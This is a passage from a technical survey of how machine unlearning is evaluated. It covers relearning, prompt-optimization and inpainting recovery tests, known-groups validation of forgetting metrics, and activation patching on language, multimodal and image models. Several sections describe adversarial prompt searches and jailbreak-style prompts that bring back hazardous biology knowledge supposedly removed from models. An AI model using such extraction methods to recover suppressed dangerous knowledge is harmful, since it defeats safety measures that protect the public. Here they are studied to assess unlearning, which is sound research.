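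Part of the rise may come from learning to reply with a letter, but a model that knows nothing cannot get beyond 25% that way. To score higher, it would need some pattern in the questions. For example, one TOFU author born in Kuwait City is named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, and a model might pick that name from four options without having read about the author. The result also depends on how the questions were divided between training and testing. Feng and colleagues say the two sets are about different people, but 500 questions drawn at random from 2,000 would include at least one about roughly 94% of the authors. Unless each author's questions were kept in the same set, the model may have learned facts about the same authors it was later tested on.

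A prompt can carry information too. The text that Łucki and colleagues' search added to the WMDP biology questions, which brought the RMU model back to about 54%, was 100 tokens long (tokens are words or parts of words). Feng and colleagues compare the information needed for such a score with the information a prompt can hold. Picking one of four options takes 2 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 15:

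needed: 1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

available: 100 tokens × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

They conclude that the prompt may already contain enough information to produce the correct answers.

The first figure is too high, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right. For four equally likely options and an error rate e, information theory gives a minimum per question of

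bits = 2 − H(e) − e × log₂ 3, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

H(e) is the remaining uncertainty about whether an answer is right. The last term is the uncertainty about which of the other three options is correct when the answer is wrong. For pure guessing, e is 0.75 and the formula gives zero. For 55% accuracy, e is 0.45 and the result is 2 − 0.99 − 0.71, or about 0.3 bits per question. Reaching that accuracy on all 1,300 questions takes only about 380 bits, and the prompt can hold roughly four times that.

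But capacity only shows that a prompt could carry the answers, which still have to come from somewhere. Łucki and colleagues used fewer than ten questions in their search, and the answers to those amount to less than 20 bits. Any further information in the prompt about the other questions had to come from the two models used in the search. One was the unlearned model, and if it supplied the answers, then it still had them, which is what the test is meant to detect. The other was the original model, which was involved because the search also favours prompts that bring the unlearned model's activations closer to the original's. This could leak answers from the original model into the prompt, but the leak would be limited because the search compares activations on only a few questions.

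A prompt could also raise accuracy without containing any particular answer. For example, if WMDP's correct options were usually the longest, a prompt that pushed the model towards long options could raise accuracy using very few bits. Running the same prompt search on a model that never had the knowledge would reveal such a shortcut.

Feng and colleagues tried to show that a prompt can inject answers. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted, used seven questions to optimize a prompt on this copy, and then gave the prompt to the ordinary model. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Answers could leak easily in this setup because the copy had seen every answer in the test. Łucki and colleagues did not train either of their models on the test answers.

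The ordinary model had not undergone unlearning, so the rise may have occurred because the prompt helped it use what it already knew, not because the prompt injected knowledge. Optimizing a second prompt on the ordinary model with the same seven questions would distinguish between these explanations. If this prompt worked equally well, the answers the copy memorized would have contributed nothing to the rise.

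### Different ways to mark the same question

Instead of taking the most probable letter, as WMDP usually does, an evaluator can compare the probability of each option's wording, averaged over its tokens so that long options are not at a disadvantage. One WMDP question asks which animal a study used to assess chronic kidney failure. With invented numbers, a model might respond like this:

| Option | Probability of the letter | Average log probability of the wording |
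|---|---|---|
| A. Pigs | 0.15 | −3.1 |
| B. Goats | 0.10 | −4.0 |
| C. Rats | 0.45 | −2.8 |
| D. Mice | 0.30 | −2.2 |

If the correct answer is rats, the model's answer is counted as right when scored by letter but wrong when scored by wording. Under a third rule, the model writes a reply, which is counted as right if it gives the correct answer.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse the result of a recovery test. With an optimized prompt of the kind Łucki and colleagues used, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% accuracy by letter but only 26.3% by free generation, where the prompt made little difference. After further training, the unlearned models similarly tended to return to their original accuracy when scored by letter but not when scored by wording, and NPO recovered least.

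Feng and colleagues infer that recovery tests may exaggerate how much knowledge a model retains. However, a model that picks the right multiple-choice answer far more often than chance must have some information about the answers, unless the test or a pattern in the questions provided it. Failure to write the answer is weaker evidence that the model lacks this information, because unlearning can damage its ability to write about the topic, as Fan and colleagues saw with NPO.

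Feng and colleagues also compared RMU and NPO in three answer formats on WMDP's first 100 biology questions. For each question, a search looked for a short text that would make the model give the correct answer. The score is the share of questions for which the search succeeded, so a lower score suggests better unlearning:

| Task for the model | RMU, compared with the original model | NPO, compared with the original model |
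|---|---|---|
| Rank the correct letter above the other three | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| Rank the correct answer above every other token in the vocabulary | Much lower | Much lower, but slightly higher than RMU |
| Write the correct answer | Lower | Higher |

The methods are nearly tied in the first format, and RMU has a small lead in the second. In the third, NPO appears to have made the knowledge easier to extract. A developer could reasonably choose either method based on the first format, but only RMU based on the third.

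Even the third result depends on which statistic is used. Feng and colleagues also report the adversarial compression ratio, which divides the length of the answer by the length of the shortest added text that produces it. A higher ratio means the answer is easier to extract. The median for written answers was 2.50 for the original model, 1.58 for NPO and 1.25 for RMU, so by this measure NPO made the answers harder to extract.

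These searches can also inject answers. Each one targets the correct answer to a single question, and in the first two formats it can use five tokens, or about 75 bits, to convey a choice that takes only 2 bits to specify. Success in those formats is therefore little evidence of what the model had retained. The compression ratio is more informative because a ratio above 1 means the model produced a longer text than the search added.

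The format of the training material also affects recovery. Feng and colleagues took a model unlearned with NPO on multiple-choice questions and another unlearned with RMU on ordinary text, and trained each on retain material in both formats. Recovery tended to need fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. An evaluator who does not know which format the developer used for unlearning could choose the wrong one and miss knowledge the model still has.

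### Image tests that supply part of the picture

A recovery test for an image generator can supply part of the target directly. In their inpainting test, Lu and colleagues covered a square in the middle of a picture of the target and had the edited generator fill it in. In their completion test, the unedited generator ran the first 5 or 10 of the 50 steps in making a picture, and the edited generator ran the rest. The percentages below give the share of images in which a classifier recognized the target.

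| Generator | Inpainting, whole picture | Inpainting, CLIP score inside the square | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 77.7% | 29.5 | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| UCE | 69.1% | 26.9 | 42.7% | 62.1% |
| ESD, version x | 69.1% | 26.8 | 37.8% | 54.8% |
| ESD, version u | 68.5% | 23.9 | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| RECE | 68.2% | 26.3 | 36.5% | 45.4% |
| Task vectors | 66.8% | 25.9 | 2.4% | 6.1% |
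| STEREO | 63.8% | 22.7 | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 61.7% | 24.8 | 1.1% | 3.2% |

All seven methods failed according to the inpainting percentages, but these are hard to interpret because about 81% of the image given to the classifier comes from the original picture. The picture is 512 pixels on each side, and the covered square is 225. A church may therefore still be recognizable whatever the generator puts in the square. To interpret the 61.7% to 69.1%, we would need the classifier's accuracy when the square is left blank. If that were 60%, the edited generators would have added only 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points.

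Lu and colleagues avoided this problem with the CLIP score by measuring it only inside the square. This changes the ranking of the methods, with ESD-u close to the worst by the classifier but second best by CLIP. Even inside the square, though, a generator can extend a wall or a patch of fur from the surroundings without being able to draw a church or a spaniel.

The completion results show the effect of the supplied material more directly. STEREO's rate rises from 3.2% to 21.2% when the unedited generator does ten steps instead of five, although the edited generator is the same in both cases. The percentages therefore don't measure what the edited generator can produce by itself. Comparing methods after the same number of steps is more useful, since the supplied material can't explain why UCE reaches 42.7% and gradient ascent 1.1%. Gradient ascent's general damage to the generator may explain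 part of that gap.

### The same test on a retain model

The most direct control is to run the recovery test on a retain model, which was trained without the forget set. Any gain in the retain model must come from the test itself or from patterns in the questions, so only a larger gain in the unlearned model is evidence that knowledge survived. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) ran this control on small image generators. They unlearned the digit 1 from a generator of handwritten digits and male faces from a generator of celebrity portraits. They then trained each unlearned generator and a retain model on 20 examples of the forgotten class for 50 steps, and compared how often the class appeared.

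The two datasets gave opposite results. The unlearned face generators recovered 1.33 to 1.53 times as much as the retain model, which suggests that they still had some of the forgotten material. The unlearned digit generators recovered only 0.00 to 0.32 times as much. Without the retain model for comparison, an evaluator might have counted any return of the digit as failed unlearning, even though the retain model, which was trained without that digit, learned it better.

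The evidence for each dataset comes from one training run per generator and 128 images per measurement. All the ratios for a dataset share one retain model, so an unusually poor run of that model would raise them all. The score of 0.00 came from gradient ascent, which had left the generator producing unrecognizable images, so it is weak evidence of removal. Under the retraining definition, relearning much more slowly than the retain model also counts as a failure.

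Fast recovery alone does not prove that knowledge remained. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical counterexample, a model that has no information about the target and still recovers in one training step.

### Retraining on unrelated facts

Training a retain model takes too much compute when the knowledge to be removed comes from a language model's main training. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that does not need one. They choose facts that can't be inferred from one another, unlearn all of them, retrain the model on four fifths of them and test it on the rest. For example, learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 does not help anyone choose between 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978 for the year Juan Carlos I became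 King of Spain. If the model can answer the held-out questions after this retraining, it must still have had information about them after unlearning.

Finding such facts takes work. WMDP has questions that repeat each other or depend on the same information, so Deeb and Roger cut its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785. They also used events of the 20th century and groups of MMLU subjects with little in common. Each test had 628 questions for retraining and 157 held out. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions. Their measure is

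recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Also retraining the original model controls for anything that would help both models, such as practice with the format. For Llama 3 8B, the recovery rate was at least 88% on all three sets of facts with each of three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on retain data, and training on wrong answers.

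The figure slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because the formula does not subtract chance accuracy. If the original model scored 80%, an unlearned model that only guessed would already have a recovery rate of 31%. A rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 70%, so the model would still have recovered most of the knowledge, measured as 83% of the original's advantage over guessing.

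To ensure the facts were independent, Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned the model on random birth years for invented people. As a control, they retrained a model that had never seen any of these birthdays. Its best accuracy on the held-out ones, across several learning rates and six rounds of training, was 31.2%. Given that selection and a sampling error of up to 5.5 points, the result is consistent with little or no leakage. The RMU model still had a high recovery rate. This is strong evidence that RMU had hidden the birthdays, because neither the retraining nor a pattern in the questions could have supplied them.

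The other two methods had recovery rates below 35% on the birthdays. Since the original model cannot score above 100%, their accuracy was also below 35%, close to the control. These methods may have removed the birthdays, which the model learned in a short round of fine-tuning and which may have been easier to remove. But Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test could miss facts that remain in a model, each hidden in a different place.

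Researchers checked the recovery test's sensitivity by deliberately hiding birthdays in a model. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the model's layers, then trained only the second half to suppress them, which left the knowledge in place. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore detect at least one kind of hidden knowledge.

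Independence between the training and test facts is easy to lose. In an early version of the birthday data, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and the birthdays seemed to be recoverable after all three unlearning methods. Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates after a reviewer asked about them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods. It is not obvious why a few duplicates mattered so much, since training on one birth year should suggest the wrong answer for the other.

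Later work still uses this test, but *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* points out a problem with comparing methods by how far accuracy rises. A model that goes from 25% to 50% gains more than one that goes from 40% to 50%, although both end up with the same accuracy. The paper therefore also compares methods whose accuracy is nearly equal before retraining.

Requiring exact written answers is another way to rule out guessing. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had a model unlearn TOFU authors, then trained it on questions about other authors' full names. Recovery counted only if the model wrote the forgotten author's full name exactly as stored. Training on a name such as Hsiao Yun-Hwa gives no clue to a forgotten name such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, yet the forgotten names came back. After 50 steps of unlearning with gradient ascent, a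 small amount of this training restored them, while training on other facts about the forgotten authors restored none. The reason may be that unlearning had suppressed the standard sentence around a name more than the name itself. A recovery test may therefore fail only because the evaluator chose the wrong training questions.

### Two principles for recovery tests

Feng and colleagues propose two principles. The first, minimal information injection, is that a recovery test should add as little information to the model as possible. They suggest that evaluators set and disclose an "injection budget", for example in bits. But the total number of bits is a poor guide to how much a test reveals about the held-out facts. Deeb and Roger's 628 training questions contain far more information than a 100-token prompt, but almost none of it concerns those facts. A 2-bit hint, by contrast, can reveal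 a multiple-choice answer. A better budget would count only information about the held-out answers, which evaluators can estimate in practice by running the test on a model that never had the knowledge.

The second principle, downstream task awareness, is that tests should cover the ways people will use the model. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting how much a model reveals in each of several formats, and argue that a model has not truly unlearned information it can still generate in another format. By that standard, a model that scores 26.3% on written answers and 53.9% when answering by letter still fails, unless the prompt supplied the answers.

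## Experiments on models whose knowledge is known

Recovery tests are hard to interpret because nobody knows exactly what an unlearned model still contains. Researchers can avoid this problem by training models themselves, some with the target material and some without it, and checking whether a metric's scores differ between the two groups. Psychologists call this known-groups validation. Cronbach and Meehl's example is a scale of attitudes to the church, which should separate church members from people who don't attend.

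### Sixty models with known training data

In OpenUnlearning, Dorna and colleagues tested 12 metrics with this approach. They used Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and TOFU's largest forget set, which covers 20 authors. They trained 30 models on facts about these authors and 30 without those facts.

Dorna and colleagues varied the training text within each group of models, because a metric could otherwise separate the groups by reacting to exact wording. Of the models that learned the facts, ten saw the original question-answer pairs, ten saw paraphrased answers and ten saw long biographies. Of the others, ten trained only on TOFU's remaining authors, ten also saw the forget questions with wrong answers, and ten also saw biographies of celebrities. The ten models in each set covered every combination of five learning rates, which set the size of each training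 step, and two lengths of training.

They call a metric faithful if it gives higher scores to models that have the knowledge than to models that don't. They measure this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. ROUGE has an AUC of 0.79, so it puts about 711 of the 900 possible pairs in the right order.

But none of these 60 models had been trained to withhold an answer, so a metric could separate them perfectly and still miss knowledge that unlearning has suppressed. Dorna and colleagues therefore made about 400 more models using eight unlearning methods at many settings. For each metric, they kept only the models that the metric classified as unlearned and that had lost no more than 20% of their general usefulness. They then tried to change the classification in two ways.

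In the relearning test, they trained each unlearned model on the forget set for one pass and did the same to a retain model. The comparison allows for whatever the training itself teaches, which was Feng and colleagues' objection to such tests. The score is

R = min(rise in the retain model's score ÷ rise in the unlearned model's score, 1)

If the retain model's score rises from 0.40 to 0.50 and an unlearned model's rises from 0.35 to 0.60, R is 0.10 ÷ 0.25 = 0.4. The unlearned model learns the material two and a half times as fast, which suggests that the metric failed to detect knowledge that remained in it.

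The other test is quantization to 4 bits. It adds no information about the authors, so any rise counts against the metric:

Q = min(score before quantization ÷ score after quantization, 1)

(The paper prints this fraction upside down, which would penalize a fall and ignore a rise.)

Dorna and colleagues combine the results with harmonic means, first Q with R and then the result with faithfulness. For ROUGE, Q is 0.93 and R is 0.48:

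robustness = 2 × 0.93 × 0.48 ÷ (0.93 + 0.48) = 0.63

overall = 2 × 0.79 × 0.63 ÷ (0.79 + 0.63) = 0.70

These are the results for all 12 metrics:

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
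| ROUGE against a paraphrased answer | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability of the stored answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Membership inference (ZLib) | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE after a jailbreak prompt | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Membership inference (loss) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
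| Membership inference (Min-K++) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength, the best of them, depends on how much of the stored answer an evaluator must supply before the model completes the rest exactly:

extraction strength = 1 − length of the opening supplied ÷ length of the whole answer

On the ten-word answer about Carmen Montenegro, a model scores 0.2 if it must be given the first eight words before it adds "Historical Fiction", and 0.8 if it needs only the first two. Because the evaluator supplies the opening, a model can't lower its score just by starting with a refusal, which may partly explain why the metric performs well.

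Membership inference separates the 60 models nearly as well as the truth ratio does, but three of its four versions score below 0.6 on both robustness tests. A quantization score of 0.48 means roughly that the metric doubles when the weights are rounded. This is a fault if the metric is used to claim removal, because the low value before rounding was misleading. If the claim is only that an outsider can't detect the forget set from this model's outputs, that value may have been right, and the quantized model is a different model that needs its own test.

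With 30 models in each group, an AUC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the small differences in the table can't be used to rank the more faithful metrics. An uninformative metric can also get a high overall score. A metric that gave every model the same score would have an AUC of 0.5, and if it counted as perfectly robust, its overall score would be 0.67, which is at least as high as the scores of three of the four versions of membership inference.

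### When more forgetting is worse

Dorna and colleagues then used the better metrics to compare the eight unlearning methods. Their memorization score is the harmonic mean of one minus each of four metrics (extraction strength, exact memorization, paraphrased probability and truth ratio), so a higher score means more forgetting. Their privacy score measures how closely a model matches the retain model under membership inference. Utility covers general ability and the fluency of replies to the forget questions.

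In the next table, UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the stored answer's probability. AltPO trains the model to prefer plausible alternative answers, and IdkNLL and IdkDPO are two kinds of refusal training. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set. The last two columns give harmonic means with and without the privacy score.

| Model | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | With privacy | Without privacy |
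|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

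The retain model was never trained on the 20 authors, yet it scores only 0.31 for memorization, where a higher score means less memorization, because a model that has learned the style of TOFU's answers can predict many of their words. GradDiff's 0.97 is therefore far too high under the retraining definition. GradDiff has made the stored answers much less likely than they are for a model that was never trained on them, and membership inference detects this.

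GradDiff comes last when the average includes privacy and first when it doesn't. The rank correlation between the two orders is about −0.6. Without privacy, six of the eight methods also beat the retain model, which is supposed to show what success looks like. (The paper repeats 0.58 for the retain model in that column, but the harmonic mean of 0.31 and 0.99 is 0.47.)

The choice of settings matters as much as the average. Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 trials and picked the best by memorization and utility, because in practice a developer has no retain model to measure privacy against. That rule favours settings that forget too much. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) ranked the same eight methods on the same forget set but also used privacy to choose the settings. AltPO's privacy score rose from 0.06 to 0.95, and it came first.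 SimNPO fell to third, and UNDIAL fell from third to seventh. The two searches covered slightly different settings, but a change this large suggests that the earlier ranking depended partly on the rule used to choose settings.

### Activation patching

Every metric so far uses a model's outputs or the probabilities it assigns to them. Lee, Kim and Jo also propose a test of activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. While the original model processes a question and its stored answer, an evaluator replaces the activations at one layer with those of the retain model or the unlearned model and measures how far the probability of the answer falls.

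Activations from the retain model should lower the probability at layers where the original model carries the fact, because the retain model doesn't have it. If unlearning removed the fact, activations from the unlearned model should do the same amount of damage. For each layer,

share erased = fall with the unlearned model's activations ÷ fall with the retain model's activations

limited to between 0 and 1. The Unlearning Depth Score averages these shares, giving more weight to layers where the retain model's activations cause a larger fall. The paper works through one answer, "historical fiction", for a model with refusal training (falls are in average log probability):

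| Layer | Fall, retain model | Fall, unlearned model | Share erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

The erasure score over all the layers that count is 0.209, so most of the fact is still there. A simpler technique, the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations directly into word probabilities, gives the same answer an erasure score of 0.801. Unlearning had apparently changed the form of the activations, so that the direct conversion failed but the original model's later layers could still use them. This is good evidence that the fact wasn't removed, but it doesn't show that the unlearned model itself could produce the answer, since the original model did the rest of the processing.

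Lee and colleagues compared the new score with 19 other metrics, using two groups of 30 models as before and 150 unlearned models. They also changed the robustness formulas. Quantization can damage a model's writing and so lower its ROUGE score whatever it knows, and the earlier formula ignores such falls. Their version penalizes a change in either direction:

Q = 1 − |after − before| ÷ (|after| + |before|)

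The relearning formula has the same form, with the two models' rises in place of the scores before and after. The table shows how some metrics fared in the two studies:

| Metric | Overall, Dorna and colleagues | Overall, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | – | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | – | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.875 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.67 | 0.774 |
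| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.542 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.456 |

Among the metrics that need only outputs, extraction strength is still the best overall and the truth ratio is still the most faithful, at 0.947. The ranking below extraction strength is much less stable. Min-K membership inference overtakes the truth ratio, and its quantization score rises from 0.48 to 0.923.

The new formula explains only part of that rise. It penalizes the same increase less, but this would raise 0.48 to at most 0.65. The rest probably comes from differences between the models. Dorna and colleagues quantized only models unlearned at their lowest learning rate, where rounding cancels the most unlearning. Lee and colleagues' 150 models include some unlearned at rates at least five times as high. How fragile membership inference appears therefore depends heavily on the learning rate used for unlearning.

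The depth score's first place comes from the people who designed both the score and the new formulas, so it needs independent replication. The score also has an advantage because it measures distance from a retain model, and the models without the knowledge were trained much like one. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), another internal measure, checks whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. It has the same advantage but an AUC of only 0.648, so comparison with a retain model isn't enough by itself to produce a high AUC.

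In a separate check, models trained without 10%, 50% and all of the forget set scored 0.153, 0.496 and 1.000. This is stronger evidence for the score than separating two groups, because the score also tracks how much of the material a model was trained on. But the score can't detect forgetting beyond the level of the retain model, because its maximum is 1.

### Word overlap in multimodal models

The best metric for text models may not be the best for multimodal models, which take images as well as text. *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated the known-groups test with 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open multimodal model, using MLLMU-Bench, a set of invented personal profiles with pictures.

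| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.910 | 0.993 | 0.950 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.870 | 0.978 | 0.921 |
| Truth ratio | 0.814 | 0.996 | 0.896 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.991 | 0.804 | 0.888 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.604 | 0.954 | 0.740 |

BLEU, which counts short runs of words that a reply shares with the stored answer, performs best overall. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the basis of TOFU's forget quality, separates the two groups almost perfectly but is less robust. Multiple-choice accuracy barely separates them, which is worrying because many benchmarks rely on it.

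ROUGE scores 0.964 for relearning here, compared with 0.48 on TOFU. Given this gap, it is unsafe to assume that a ranking of metrics on one benchmark will hold on another. Chen and colleagues caution that overlap measures may depend on how closely replies match the wording of the reference answers.

They also ranked ten unlearning methods by the plain average of forget quality, utility and robustness. Gradient ascent with retain training and MIP-Editor, a method that edits selected neurons, tied for first place at 0.647. With a harmonic mean, MIP-Editor would stay first, but gradient ascent would fall to fifth because its utility is lower.

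Two models in that comparison have known histories. The original model, which was trained on the profiles and has unlearned nothing, scores 0.622, and the retain model, which never saw them, scores 0.638. The original model outscores three of the ten unlearning methods, and three others outscore the retain model. On forget quality alone, the original and retain models score 0.687 and 0.696. A combined score that hardly distinguishes these two models is little help in judging the unlearning methods, even if some of its component metrics are faithful.

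### An audit of 234 multimodal models

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, checked the testing procedure for faults before comparing methods. They used multiple-choice questions about images and found three kinds of problem.

The same question can end up in both the forget set and the retain set. MMBench, a popular test for multimodal models, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because it repeats each one with the answer options in a different order. In a random sample of 1,000 rows, with 100 to forget and 900 to keep, about half of the forget questions had a copy in the retain set. Training on the retain set would then include questions the model is supposed to forget.

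A lenient scoring rule, such as one that accepts any reply containing the correct letter anywhere, can hide what a model has memorized. When Khan and colleagues left the options out of the prompt, as some testing code does, an untrained base model scored 0.87 for the correct letter and 0.84 for a deliberately wrong one. On models that had memorized the forget set, this scoring reduced the gap between the original and retain models from 18 points to 4 on MMBench, and from 18 to −1 on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions.

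Coding errors can stop the original model from memorizing the forget set. With correct code, training raised accuracy on the forget questions by 31 points more than on other questions. Training for a single pass reduced this gap to 2 points, and calculating the loss over the whole prompt instead of just the answer reduced it to −4. Both runs finished without an error message. Unlearning would later have appeared to work very well on these models because they had not memorized the forget set.

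After removing these faults, Khan and colleagues applied six methods at three learning rates to three multimodal models, which gave 234 unlearned models. They measured each one's distance from a retain model by accuracy on the forget set (FA) and the retain set (RA):

D = |FA_unlearned − FA_retain| + |RA_unlearned − RA_retain|

For LLaVA on MMBench, the original model correctly answers 99% of the forget questions and 95% of the retain questions, while the retain model correctly answers 81% and 96%. Before any unlearning, the distance between the two models is therefore 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.19. The retain model can answer most of the forget questions because it learned the answers from other training, so a method that pushes accuracy on them far below 81% overshoots the target.

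Of the 234 unlearned models, 170 were still usable, with at least 70% accuracy on the retain set. Of these, 132 (78%) were closer to the retain model in accuracy than the original model was, but 159 (94%) were farther from it in their internal activations.

The 94% shows that the methods do not lead towards the retain model, but it doesn't prove that the forgotten answers remain. A model's activations consist of thousands of numbers, and almost any change to so many numbers moves them away from a given target unless the change is aimed at it.

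Better evidence of suppression comes from 36 extra unlearned models. Their originals had seen each question with its options in several orders, and so had learned the answer's content as well as its letter. On ScienceQA, the unlearned models seemed to have forgotten some questions but answered 25% of them correctly in all the other option orders, compared with 6% for the retain model. On MMBench the figures were 9% and 7%, so there was little sign of hidden knowledge.

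Membership inference did not track the reference. Its score had a correlation of −0.14 with the distance D (95% interval −0.33 to 0.06), whereas a useful measure would show a clear positive correlation. In one case the attack separated the forget set from unseen questions better on the retain model (0.19) than on the original (0.01), although only the original had been trained on the forget set. Khan and colleagues tested one fairly simple attack, and stronger ones might do better.

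At the lowest learning rate on MMBench, methods with lower forget accuracy were generally closer to the retain model. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.87 on a scale from −1 to 1. At the highest rate, where updates were strongest, it was −1, so methods with lower forget accuracy were always farther from the retain model. A different method was closest to the retain model at each of the three rates.

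In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal with GEMMU, a benchmark of real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. They compared RMU with gradient ascent plus a drift penalty, scoring each by how far accuracy on the retain set exceeded accuracy on the forget set. RMU won clearly at a learning rate of 0.00001, where gradient ascent seemed to do nothing. At 0.00005, gradient ascent won by a wide margin. Many benchmarks apply one setting to every method, and these two settings would have led to opposite conclusions. GEMMU therefore tunes each method separately, using pictures and questions that are not in the test.

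### Image classifiers with new outputs and old features

Scores and internal activations also diverge in simpler models. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, had image classifiers forget 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and compared them with a classifier retrained on the other 900. They measured the similarity of internal features with centered kernel alignment (CKA), using a separate set of pictures of household and office objects.

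| Model | Accuracy, forgotten classes | Accuracy, other classes | Feature similarity to retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 80.1% | 89.8% |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 76.0% | 100% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0% | 79.5% | 91.6% |
| DUCK | 0.9% | 74.6% | 90.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5% | 11.4% | 8.3% |
| Random labels | 6.3% | 14.3% | 6.3% |

Pseudo-labelling teaches the classifier to give each forgotten picture the most likely label among the remaining classes, and DUCK moves the picture's features towards the nearest wrong class. Both nearly match the retrained model's accuracy. Yet every method Kim and colleagues tested left the model with features more similar to the original model's than to the retrained model's. Changing only the final layer, which turns features into labels, gave similar results to changing the whole network, so the methods seem to have altered mainly that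 layer. Gradient ascent and random labels did change the features, but ruined them.

CKA is weak evidence on its own. The original and retrained models are already about 90% similar, so a method that did not change the features would score well, and Lee and colleagues found that CKA separates known groups poorly. Kim and colleagues' test on bird photographs is more informative. They classified each photograph by finding the photographs with the most similar features in a given model. Accuracy was 43.4% with the original model's features, 36.9% with the retrained model's, and 43.3% with those left after pseudo-labelling. Pseudo-labelling had apparently preserved whatever advantage the features gained from the forgotten classes, and anyone who attached a new final layer could use it.

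Kim and colleagues also made the task harder by having models forget the classes most similar to those in the later test. As they increased the number of forgotten classes from 100 to 300, the accuracy-based scores for pseudo-labelling and DUCK stayed high, but the feature-based scores fell.

### Limits of these experiments

Most of these experiments use small models. Both tests of text metrics used a model with a billion parameters and one benchmark, TOFU, although Lee and colleagues checked part of their method on models with up to 8 billion. The multimodal experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion. Nobody has repeated the full tests on models close in size to the largest current ones, where training separate groups of models would cost far more.

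The language and multimodal models with known histories also learned the target through fine-tuning. Chew and colleagues compared such knowledge with knowledge from a model's main training, using invented and real people and landmarks. Under NPO, accuracy on the invented ones collapsed within the first pass of training, while accuracy on the real ones declined much more slowly. One reason may be that a developer can, in principle, undo fine-tuning by returning to the earlier weights, but has no such shortcut for facts from the main training. A metric that works on fine-tuned facts may therefore miss remnants of facts from the main training, which unlearning could leave elsewhere in the model.

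Khan and colleagues trained a single retain model as the reference for each combination of model and benchmark, and they point out that other valid ones may exist. Without a second retain model trained from a different random start, we can't tell how much of the distance in activation space is ordinary variation between such models. The reference also depends on what the retain set contains. In their main experiments, the retain models still answered 77% to 82% of the forget questions, so a model that matches them has not lost the capability.
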